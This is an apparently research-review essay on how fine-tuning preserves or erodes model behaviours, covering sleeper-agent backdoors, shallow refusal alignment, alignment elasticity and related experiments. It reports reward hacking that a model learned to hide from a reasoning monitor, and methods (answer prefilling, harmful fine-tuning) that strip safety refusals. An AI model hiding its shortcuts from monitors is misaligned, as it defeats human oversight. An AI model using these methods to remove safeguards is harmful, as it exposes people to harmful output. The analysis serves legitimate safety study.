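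Very few prompts leave the relevant parts of a large language model completely inactive, and even weak connections can matter. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained a small Llama model to continue lists of numbers with random numbers from 0 to 999. For each number in the training answers, they used an inner product to estimate whether learning it would push the model toward naming the elephant as its favorite animal. They then trained fresh copies on the same lists but left out of the loss the 27% of numbers estimated to push the model hardest away from that answer. The copies named the elephant 80% of the time, up from 17% before any training.

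Leaving out the numbers that most favored elephants instead brought the rate down to almost zero. The effect didn't depend on just a few numbers. When Long and Paulo left out one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from one end of the ranking to the other. These results are preliminary, and they depended on selecting which numbers to leave out. Leaving out a random 27% had almost no effect, presumably because the many small pushes canceled. So unrelated data can change a behavior a lot, but only if its small overlaps mostly point the same way.

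### Why the estimate fails over long training

The formula uses the gradients at the current weights, and both change as the weights change. Long and Paulo saw this when they computed the overlaps on the original model rather than on a copy that had already trained on the numbers. Leaving out the numbers ranked as anti-elephant on the original model raised the elephant rate to only about 25–28%.

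Multiplying the effect of one step by 10,000 can even give an impossible answer. A response that the model gives 90% of the time has a loss of 0.11. With a constant overlap of 0.05, the estimated drop in loss is 0.5, but a loss can't go below zero. In practice, the gradient would shrink as the response approached certainty.

The estimate is usually good for small weight changes. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) found that it closely matched the real effect of small and moderate steps on one layer of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, but broke down for very large ones. In *ASCENT* (2026), predicted changes in a model's safety correlated with the scores of two automatic judges at 0.92 and 0.84, and the agreement weakened when the update was twice as large.

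However, losing a behavior can require more than a small change to the weights. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured the margin by which models favored the right answer to factual questions. A first-order model predicted changes in these margins with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998, but forecasts of which facts a model would forget failed. In the smallest model, forgetting required changes to the weights far outside the region where they had checked the predictions.

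An overlap can also start at zero and grow. Suppose the new training has the loss −a − ab, where a and b are weights that start at zero, and the old behavior depends only on b. The loss's slope with respect to b is −a, which is zero at first, so the first step changes only a. The slope is then no longer zero, so later steps change b too. With a learning rate of 0.01, b reaches about 0.0045 after 10 steps and 0.54 after 100.

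Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a general version of this for models whose safe behavior starts at its best possible setting. If the curvature of the new loss bends training toward the sensitive weights, the distance moved in those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The harm grows with the square of that distance, and so at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At that rate, ten times as much training does about 10,000 times as much harm.

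This holds only early in training and only if the curvature does bend that way. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the curvature in real models because it would have taken too much computation. Instead, they tested whether the overall change to the weights fell in sensitive directions, using models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights and seven datasets. This overlap mostly separated the datasets that made models more harmful from those that did little damage under full-weight fine-tuning, but not under LoRA. The experiments support the idea that overlap matters, but they don't test the fourth-power law.

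### Training that agrees with the old behavior

In 2026, researchers directly tested whether training changes behavior on prompts that aren't in the training data. They compared two behaviors that match on all the training prompts but differ on the test prompts. For example, each prompt might include a language tag and an instruction to follow it. During training, the tag is always English and the model answers in English, so a model that follows the tag would look identical to one that always uses English. The test prompts have a Spanish tag, so the two models would answer in different languages.

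The researchers call this behavior-compatible training, because the model can go through it without changing. Training a sleeper agent on ordinary answers has the same structure. But here the researchers mostly used a behavior the model already had, rather than planting one. The model was a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, and the old behavior was its habit of following instructions. They tried four training methods: supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers, fine-tuning on the model's own answers (self-distillation), and two versions of reinforcement learning with different rewards.

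They counted the training as causing "transfer" if the model switched to the alternative behavior on test prompts and kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still be damaged, they later also required it to keep more than 90% of its performance on both difficult mathematics problems and FollowBench, a test of instruction following.

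Training often changed the model's behavior on prompts that weren't in the training data. After training on prompts with English tags, the model answered in English even on prompts with Spanish tags. After training on mathematics questions with an instruction to answer correctly, it also answered correctly when told to play a careless student and make a mistake. In the examples that used another model's answers as training data, the model already behaved as intended on at least 95% of the training prompts before training, and that share didn't rise during training.

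The model followed the test instructions before training, and its teacher would have too if asked, so the model's later disobedience wasn't simply copied from the teacher. Training on another model's answers caused transfer most often, but self-distillation and reinforcement learning sometimes did too.

### Flags and varied training data

Transfer happened most reliably with prompts the researchers call flags, which give both branches of a rule and then state which one applies. One flag, similar to the date triggers in some backdoor experiments, told the model to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and formally otherwise. The year was always 2025 in training. When it was 2026 in the test, the model kept writing like a seven-year-old.

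To check whether the flag mattered, the researchers rewrote several of these prompts as direct requests. The training prompt asked for one style and the test prompt for the other, without stating the whole rule. Transfer became much less common, although the pairs of behaviors were the same. The researchers had designed the original rules for an earlier project, before they thought of this comparison, so they hadn't picked them to favor the result.

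Varied training data protected the old behavior. When the tag could say English, French or German during training, the model still switched to Spanish when asked. But training on English, British English and Scottish English, which are all the same language, left the model answering in English even when the tag said Spanish.

| Training prompts asked for | Test prompts asked for | Did the model still obey? |
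|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | No |
| Spanish | English | Yes |
| English, French or German | Spanish | Yes |
| English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | No |
| A mention of elephants | A mention of cats | Yes |
| A mention of plants | A mention of animals | No |

It's hard to find a single rule behind these results. Swapping English and Spanish reversed the outcome, perhaps because Qwen had seen more English, though the researchers find that explanation unsatisfying. It's also unclear why training on elephants doesn't change the model's behavior on cats when training on plants changes its behavior on animals. The number of steps before transfer also varied, in some cases by a factor of nearly four, between runs that differed only in their random settings.

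Adding ordinary instruction-following examples did little to protect the old behavior, even when they made up 90% of the data. Transfer usually took less than ten times as many steps as before, even though only a tenth of the examples came from the original training set. Telling the model during training that other prompts might ask for something different didn't help either. A model's general habit of following instructions evidently doesn't protect every specific case of it.

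Flags can also undermine inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to cheat on the tasks where it might learn to cheat, hoping that it will cheat only when told to. Inoculation substantially reduced cheating in a smaller Qwen model. But when the researchers expressed the permission as a flag set to 0 or 1, the model cheated at least as much as without inoculation. Rewording the test prompt made the method work again, so the failure seems to have depended on the training and test prompts being almost identical.

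### Learning rate and model size

In the first-order estimate, only the learning rate times the number of steps matters, so a tenth of the learning rate should need ten times as many steps. In companion experiments, the researchers compared learning rates that differed by factors of 6 to 30 and found that this estimate can be badly wrong. The lower rate sometimes failed to cause transfer after six times as many steps as the estimate predicts, and in some cases after 50 times as many.

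Random drift doesn't fully explain the gap. In Luo and colleagues' account of forgetting, a random change at a learning rate 30 times lower would need 30 times as many steps as proportional scaling predicts, which is still less than 50 times. Some of these behaviors must have barely changed under small steps but been lost under large ones. That would fit a buffer with a limit, but it would also fit instability at high learning rates. The researchers didn't measure how far the relevant weights moved.

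High learning rates also damaged some of the models' other abilities. A small number of examples (10 or 40 in the cases described) often restored most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the old behavior. The researchers suspect that the training had only suppressed those abilities.

Smaller Qwen models kept the old behavior more often than larger ones. The researchers expected the opposite, but the result is consistent with the sleeper-agent replication. The trend is uncertain because the best learning rate might depend on model size in a way they didn't account for. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a larger model's behavior is more likely to survive training that never reaches it.

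### Is it just damage?

A commenter on the experiments suggested a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning on almost anything may make a model worse at following instructions. Ignoring a Spanish tag may then be just one of many new mistakes, and it would look like a strange generalization only because the researchers had tested for it.

The commenter pointed to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, in which researchers trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers. Its score on IF-eval, another test of instruction following, fell at any practical learning rate. Although the model initially matches the data on average, each small batch differs from that average by chance, so its gradient isn't zero. The resulting updates change the model while the data stay fixed, so after a few steps it is learning from answers that are no longer quite its own.

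Thinking Machines found a much larger loss when it trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents. The model's IF-eval score fell from 85% to 45%, although the documents were not meant to teach it anything about following instructions. Training on unrelated data can therefore still weaken a behavior. When ordinary chat made up 30% of the training data, the score fell only to 79%.

One of the researchers replied that general damage shouldn't explain the results at a learning rate of 0.00005, where transfer was common but scores on instruction-following tests held up. They agreed that some runs at higher rates had done more damage than they would like, and added the stricter criteria in response. Self-distillation looked better under those criteria than before because it did less damage, and their other broad conclusions still held.

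The commenter also noted that the objection couldn't explain transfer under reinforcement learning, where the model trains throughout on new answers it generates itself. General damage also doesn't easily explain why varied languages protected the response to a Spanish tag, or why flags failed so much more often than direct requests. General damage probably contributed to the results of some runs at high learning rates.

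### Why an untested rule might fade

A very small model shows how training on one setting of a flag can change the response to another. Let its output be

w × flag + b

where 1 means English and 0 means Spanish. At first w is 1 and b is 0, so the model obeys the flag. If the flag is always 1 during training, the model is right whenever w + b = 1, including when w and b are both 0.5. Many training recipes add a penalty on large weights, and w² + b² is 1 for the original setting but only 0.5 for the equal one. Training with such a penalty would therefore drift toward the equal setting. A flag of 0 would then give 0.5, halfway to English, although no training example had asked for that.

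The two cases also share the weight b, so their gradients overlap even without a penalty. If training pushes the output up by 0.2 when the flag is 1, it raises w and b by 0.1 each, so the output for a flag of 0 rises by 0.1. Training on both flag values would prevent this, because only w = 1 and b = 0 then gives the right output every time. Varied tags may have helped for a similar reason, since a model that has to use the tag in training will probably still use it in the test.

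The researchers discuss a penalty of this kind as one possible cause. Their main doubt is that the penalty should also wear away other abilities that the training data don't use, but most of those survived. They also considered whether ignoring an instruction "saves work" for a network, but found it hard to say in advance what counts as work.

A third possibility is that the simpler rule is slightly more reliable. Suppose a model mixes two rules, one that obeys the tag and gets the language right 98% of the time in training, and one that always uses English and is never wrong. If each round of training favors the rules in proportion to their success, the fixed rule's weight relative to the other grows about 57-fold in 200 rounds. Data that seemed neutral would then weakly favor the fixed rule. This can't be the general explanation, because self-distillation also caused transfer, even though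 changing the model's behavior offered no advantage there on average. Transfer also didn't closely follow the changes in training loss.

These results weaken the case that a lack of training pressure fully explains why behaviors persist. That explanation still fits the experiments that trained on the trigger, but training without the trigger can also put pressure on the behavior. When a behavior survives such training, something else may have helped protect it.

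### Eyes in the dark

Biologists have long argued about a similar question: why many populations of cave fish have lost their eyes. Darwin attributed the loss to disuse. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* explains this idea in modern terms. Fish in dark caves don't need to see, so natural selection stops removing mutations that damage sight, and these can accumulate. But mutation alone would take a very long time to make a whole population blind. Chance differences in which fish leave offspring could speed this up, and so could selection, if eyes are a disadvantage in the dark.

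*Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations* argues that disuse alone doesn't explain why cavefish lost traits such as eyes. It found signs of selection in genes linked to eyes, pigment and sleep in cave populations but not in their surface relatives. Sight uses a lot of energy, so losing it could be an advantage. Selection for another useful trait could also damage eyes if the same genes affect both.

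Each of these processes has a rough counterpart in fine-tuning. Mutations that selection no longer removes resemble the random part of training updates, the energy an eye uses resembles a penalty on large weights, and genes with several effects resemble weights that two behaviors share. The comparison also suggests why an unused behavior might disappear faster than it would through random drift alone, since unrelated training can change the weights it shares with other behaviors.

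A species can also lose its eyes without losing the genes for them. *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates* reports that researchers had found no mutations that completely disabled eye-specific genes in the Mexican cavefish *Astyanax mexicanus*, whose eyes are highly degenerate. Milder changes had built up, however. *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* reports that many altered genes in the cavefish are ones that the visual system uses heavily, while *Pax6*, which also helps to build the brain, was identical to the surface version. Some other cavefish have many broken vision genes but few broken genes for pigment or the body clock, probably because breaking most of those would cause other harm. The ants probably kept their hidden potential to produce supersoldiers for the same reason.

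## Does alignment training change only the surface?

Alignment training, which follows pretraining, makes a language model helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Many researchers think it changes only how the model answers and leaves intact what the model learned in pretraining, much as the cavefish *Astyanax mexicanus* lost its eyes but kept the genes for them. If so, the model should also keep things its developers would prefer it didn't have, and its refusals might be easy to remove.

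### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, without any reinforcement learning.

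Human judges then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading chatbots of the time. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as Google Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. But people's preferences depend heavily on style, so the model could have done well on this test by sounding like a good assistant, even if it couldn't solve hard problems. The training data also included 13 toxic or malicious prompts with careful replies, but the model gave safe answers to only 6 of the 10 malicious test prompts.

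The hypothesis was also hard to test, because Zhou and colleagues had not defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or the formats that alignment teaches. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reported that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from a particular task, such as school mathematics, produced much better scores on that task than fine-tuning it on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 general examples. A critic can argue from this result that the model needed more than a change of style, while a defender can reply that 1,000 examples are too few to teach mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability.

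### The shortest program that does the job

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the disputed words with a length. They define a task's complexity at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T_δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also use a model with weights θ

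The information a model contains about a task is the length of the program needed without the model minus the length needed with it. Under the hypothesis, many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

Suppose the task is to name the capitals of 195 countries. A program without a model needs a table of the answers. At 20 characters per country and 8 bits per character, the table takes 31,200 bits, and 800 bits of code bring the total to 32,000. A program that can use a pretrained model needs only the code and a 50-character instruction, or 1,200 bits. If the model gets five capitals wrong and we want a perfect score, the program must also include five corrections, for a total of 2,000 bits. The length of the program therefore depends on the score we require, which the original hypothesis didn't specify.

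Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that worked, each of which sets an upper limit on that length. The programs contained a prompt, compressed training examples, or a small LoRA addition to the weights. Earlier researchers had used the success of each method as a separate argument for the hypothesis, and measuring them all in bits makes them comparable.

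The tests covered school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and instruction following. The models were SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and two versions of Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion). After pretraining alone, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a paragraph of text, raised the larger Olmo model's mathematics score to 72.2%. A slightly shorter program raised the smaller Olmo model's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

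The best scores required much longer programs. The smaller Olmo model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score, 67.6%, and one of about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on instructions, 68.5%. SmolLM3's mathematics score kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model, which suggests that the best program replaced every weight.

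Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the mathematics and instruction tests on SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo model after all their later training (post-training). Programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes now made little difference, which fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easy to reach. But SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training may have added some ability. The developers had included training data for both tests in post-training, which probably explains part of both effects.

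The new definition still has no cutoff for how short a program must be for the change to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose not to set one, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree.

### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside small models to see what fine-tuning had changed. In one experiment, they pretrained models on tasks that included counting a given letter, mostly a, in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding 1.

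In models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining, fine-tuning on that task seems to have left the ability to count a's intact. When Jain and colleagues deleted only 5 to 15 neurons, the models went back to counting a's and became worse at counting b's. A simple calculation on the models' internal activity could also still recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call such a small, local change a wrapper because it alters the output of an old ability but not the ability itself.

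A lack of training pressure explains this better than buffering does. Once the model gets the right answer by adding 1, the loss is close to zero, so there is little pressure to change how it counts. The new task also relies on the old ability, which would help to preserve it.

Retraining gave a less striking result than deleting neurons. The models with a wrapper needed about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly again, while models that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. When pretraining had included counting b's, the ability to count a's came back in 100 to 1,000 steps.

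Jain and colleagues also trained small models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. Before further training, one of these models included twists in 12% of its stories, as did a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The table shows the results of then training both models on stories with twists.

| Steps of retraining | Fine-tuned to avoid twists | Never saw twists in pretraining |
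|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The faster start suggests suppression, although the control had caught up by the end. These percentages are also rough. Nearly all the figures for this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

The wrapper finding may not hold for every kind of fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, as is common in practice, and the higher rate changed the old abilities more. As with backdoors, stronger fine-tuning can change what weaker fine-tuning leaves intact.

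### The first few words of a refusal

In larger models, much of the visible effect of safety training is on the opening words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested models that had no safety training on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models could already complete a refusal, so safety training could succeed by teaching them only how to begin one.

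To see whether it had, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained and untrained models at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible token. Suppose there are only two possible first words, "I" and "Sure", and the trained model gives "I" a probability of 0.96 while the untrained one gives it 0.10. The divergence is then about 2.05. If two probabilities further into the answer are 0.90 and 0.88, it is only 0.002. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

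The safety training was therefore easy to get around. When Qi and colleagues supplied a long enough opening to a harmful answer, the trained models continued with harmful content more than half the time. Fine-tuning the Llama model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. This fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most.

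*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for this concentration. Once an answer begins with "I cannot", even a model without alignment training can predict the rest of the refusal fairly well, so training on the later words changes it less. This is another example of a lack of training pressure, here within a single answer.

Their proof assumes that the untrained model becomes almost certain of the later words. If it gives each one a probability above 1 − ε, changing the weights changes those probabilities at a rate below C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. For ε = 0.01, this is a tight limit of 0.14C. But in the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probabilities were closer to 0.5, where the limit is C and rules out almost nothing. The measurements do support the general idea,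 since the probabilities rose sharply after the first few words.

Even if alignment training changes a model's output only shallowly, the model can still carry internal information that an answer is harmful while producing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal activity at that marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation was clearer the later the marker came.

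Different training can also move the change to other parts of the response. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), models learn to write an assessment of the request, then a decision, then an answer. The difference from the untrained version was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. So refusals don't have to depend on a few opening words, even if ordinary safety training tends to make them do so.

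### Styles that were already there

The original hypothesis was about style. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) looked for one style, explaining by analogy, in models before and after instruction training. Xu averaged a model's internal activity on prompts that asked for an analogy, then subtracted the average for prompts that asked for a literal explanation. The result is a direction, a pattern of activity that researchers can add to the model while it runs to push its answers toward analogy.

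Xu found such a direction in all seven base models tested, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, but adding it to the Gemma base models had little effect on their answers. In the instruction-trained Gemma model with 9 billion weights, adding it raised the average score from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, though asking for an analogy did better, at 4.54. The Qwen base models already responded somewhat, which Xu attributes to the instruction data in their pretraining.

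So instruction training seems to have connected an existing style to Gemma's behavior. That supports the hypothesis, but the training also changed the style's internal pattern. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after training was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen (about 14–20 degrees) and 0.37–0.66 for Gemma (about 49–68 degrees), so Gemma's direction changed substantially. The three families also differ in many ways besides their instruction data, and Xu didn't isolate the effect of that data by training models on varying amounts of it.

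Narrow fine-tuning can leave a more obvious mark. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 model organisms built from seven models. The researchers ran each model on ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning and compared its average activity over the first five tokens. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "Culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with baking. When the researchers added this difference to the model's activity, the model wrote about baking in response to unrelated requests.

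An AI agent with access to these clues identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the model. When the researchers removed the constant difference, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. So part of what it had learned was a bias toward one subject, whatever the input. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes the model learned the intended behavior less well.

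The researchers warn that these models may not represent models with broad chat training well. This adds to the earlier doubts about using planted faults to study natural ones.

### Hiding a shortcut

Training sometimes changes what a model writes about a behavior more than it changes the behavior itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run with a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before answering.

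Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing graders the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

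If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

The model probably kept hacking because hacking still earned rewards, so we don't need to assume that anything protected the behavior from change. Training penalized the model for mentioning shortcuts, and it learned to mention them less. But it still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning remained of some use for monitoring.

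### Training that goes deeper

Some safety training does reorganize a model internally. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. They trained one copy of each on good answers alone, another on answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe, and a third with ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

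The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to 420 test prompts, many of them disguised to get past refusals.

| Model | Before training | Answers only | Answers with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the direction in each model's activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. All three training methods changed this direction, and training with reasoning had the most distinctive effect. In the Llama and Qwen models, it made the signal build up gradually through the network, while the other two methods made it peak in the middle layers. If safety training only switched on an existing refusal mechanism, we would expect the three methods to have much more similar effects.

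Pretraining still seems to have contributed to refusal. In nearly every model, activity in the first layer already affected refusal, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining had taught the model what harmful requests look like. ORPO also used a somewhat different set of examples, so the comparison with it isn't exact. The ORPO models also refused about a third of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

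These results show that alignment training can change more than the surface, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether the deeper changes last longer under later fine-tuning. Spreading a mechanism over many layers might buffer it, but unrelated training might also interfere with it in more places.

The evidence on reasoning ability is mixed. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that base and chat models differ largely in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial. But Xu cites a 2025 result by Venhoff and colleagues in which base models recovered 91% of reasoning models' performance when suitable directions were added to their internal activations. SmolLM3's improvement in mathematics suggests that post-training can raise the limit of what a model can do, even when the model already had much of the ability.

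### Why a small change can still last

A change that can be described in a few kilobytes can't necessarily be undone with a little training, because the length of the description measures only how much information the change contains. One line of code can set every weight in a model to zero, and reversing that would take a copy of the entire model. Conversely, adding a different tiny random number to each of a billion weights would take gigabytes to describe and might not affect the model's behavior at all.

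Task complexity also measures only the change from old behavior to new, as the length of the shortest program that gets the new behavior out of the pretrained model. To know how easily the old behavior could return, we would need the length of the shortest program that gets it out of the aligned model, which could be much longer or shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their framework in a similar way, to judge how much easier a dangerous task becomes when a developer releases a model's weights.

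Even a short program can be hard to find, and their measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the search for it. Suppose a model discusses a certain topic only when the prompt begins with a secret password of 16 random letters. The password contains only about 75 bits of information, but trying every possibility at a billion per second would take more than a million years.

A backdoor has much the same structure. It is a superficial change, a small addition to a working model that whoever planted it can describe in a sentence. Yet some backdoors survived training on millions of tokens that didn't include the trigger.

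Refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiment disappeared in six fine-tuning steps because the new training directly opposed them. Loss and gradients on the harmful examples were largest at the tokens where the refusals began. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, though it doesn't directly oppose them. How long a change lasts therefore depends on what the model is later trained to do. It may also depend on how much data was used in each training stage, as a proposed "elasticity" theorem predicts.

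## Why do models drift back toward what earlier training taught them?

A little fine-tuning can make an aligned model behave more like the pretrained model it came from. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity and divide it into two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior when developers try to align it. Rebound means that a more heavily aligned model returns toward that behavior faster when later training works against the alignment. Of the four explanations for persistence, elasticity comes closest to a formal theory of why models drift back.

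### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can compress it. If the model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for it, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 bits when p is 0.99. This code length is the training loss in different units, so lowering the loss on a dataset is equivalent to shortening its compressed version.

Ji and colleagues picture each dataset as a branching tree. Every path from the root is a possible response, and each branch carries the share of responses that follow it. A model of limited size can store only the top levels of the tree, and a larger model can store more of them. When one model compresses several datasets together, it has to use a single tree, whose probabilities are averages weighted by the size of each dataset:

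p = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the amounts of pretraining, alignment and new fine-tuning data, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are a branch's probabilities in those datasets. The largest dataset has the most weight in the average, so the shared code suits it best.

The theorem describes what happens as the new data begin to grow. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data. Let k be n₁/n₂, which is very large, and let l be n₃/n₂, which is very small. Then

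dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". According to the paper, both fits get worse, and the fit to the alignment data gets worse about k times as fast.

Suppose there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, and the constant is 1. If later fine-tuning adds 0.001 bits per token to the code for the pretraining data, it adds 1 bit per token to the code for the alignment data. The probability of a pretraining token would fall from 0.9 to 0.899, while the probability of an alignment token would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. Real ratios can be much lower. K2-Horizon's pretraining and mid-training used only about 50 times as many tokens as its fine-tuning.

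Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force on both springs, and each stretches by the force divided by its stiffness. With stiffnesses of 1,000 and 1 newtons per metre, a pull of 0.1 newtons stretches the first spring by a tenth of a millimetre and the second by 10 centimetres. Stiffness represents the size of a dataset and stretching represents the loss of fit, so dataset size multiplied by loss of fit is the same for both datasets.

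### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes a model that trains on all three datasets at once, but developers train on them in sequence. Suppose refusals make up 10% of the responses to a certain kind of request in the pretraining data and 90% in the alignment data. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the averaged tree gives refusal a probability of 10.08%, so alignment would have almost no effect. Real alignment training changes refusal rates a great deal because it comes last, when the model is no longer training on the pretraining data. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model would drift back after pretraining ends. The spring analogy doesn't explain this either, because a stretched spring recoils when released, while a model's weights stay where they are when training stops.

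Ji and colleagues name a different assumption as the theory's main limitation. They assume that the datasets are independent and that the response probabilities in each follow the same Pareto distribution, in which most responses have a probability near some minimum and a few are much more common. The hidden constant depends on this distribution's shape, α. In their proof, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about k/α² times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, and they assume that α is large. If α is 10, a 1,000-to-1 ratio of data makes the fit to the alignment data worsen only about 10 times as fast.

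The difference can disappear with other distributions. Suppose no response appears in more than one dataset, and the new data are a tenth the size of the alignment data. The total then grows from 1,001 units to 1,001.1, and every old response's probability shrinks by the same proportion. The codes for the pretraining and alignment data both lengthen by about 0.00014 bits per response, even though the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger.

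The paper also interprets a rise in its normalized measure as worse compression, even though it defines the measure as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression. The theorem therefore supports elasticity only weakly, and the case for it depends mainly on the experiments.

### Is it easier to train a model backward?

Ji and colleagues tested for resistance by fine-tuning a pretrained model on one dataset and saving a copy after each third of the data. Each copy then answered prompts it hadn't trained on. They trained the first copy on the second copy's answers, which moved it forward, and the second copy on the first copy's answers, which moved it backward. They did the same with the other pairs. For Llama2-7B and Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the training loss was lower going backward (0.1589) than forward (0.2018).

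The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. The largest gap was 0.2268 against 0.3229, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. In six comparisons the two losses differed by less than 2%, and four of those six used safety data, the kind most relevant to alignment. The paper doesn't report how much these losses vary between runs. The comparisons also aren't fully independent, because they share some copies, but chance is still unlikely to have made the backward loss lower all 27 times.

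The difference is harder to interpret, because training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is. If the earlier copies produced more predictable answers, the backward loss would be lower even without any pull toward pretraining. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would have helped rule this out. The backward path also led to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not to the pretrained model itself.

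### Why heavily trained models fall further

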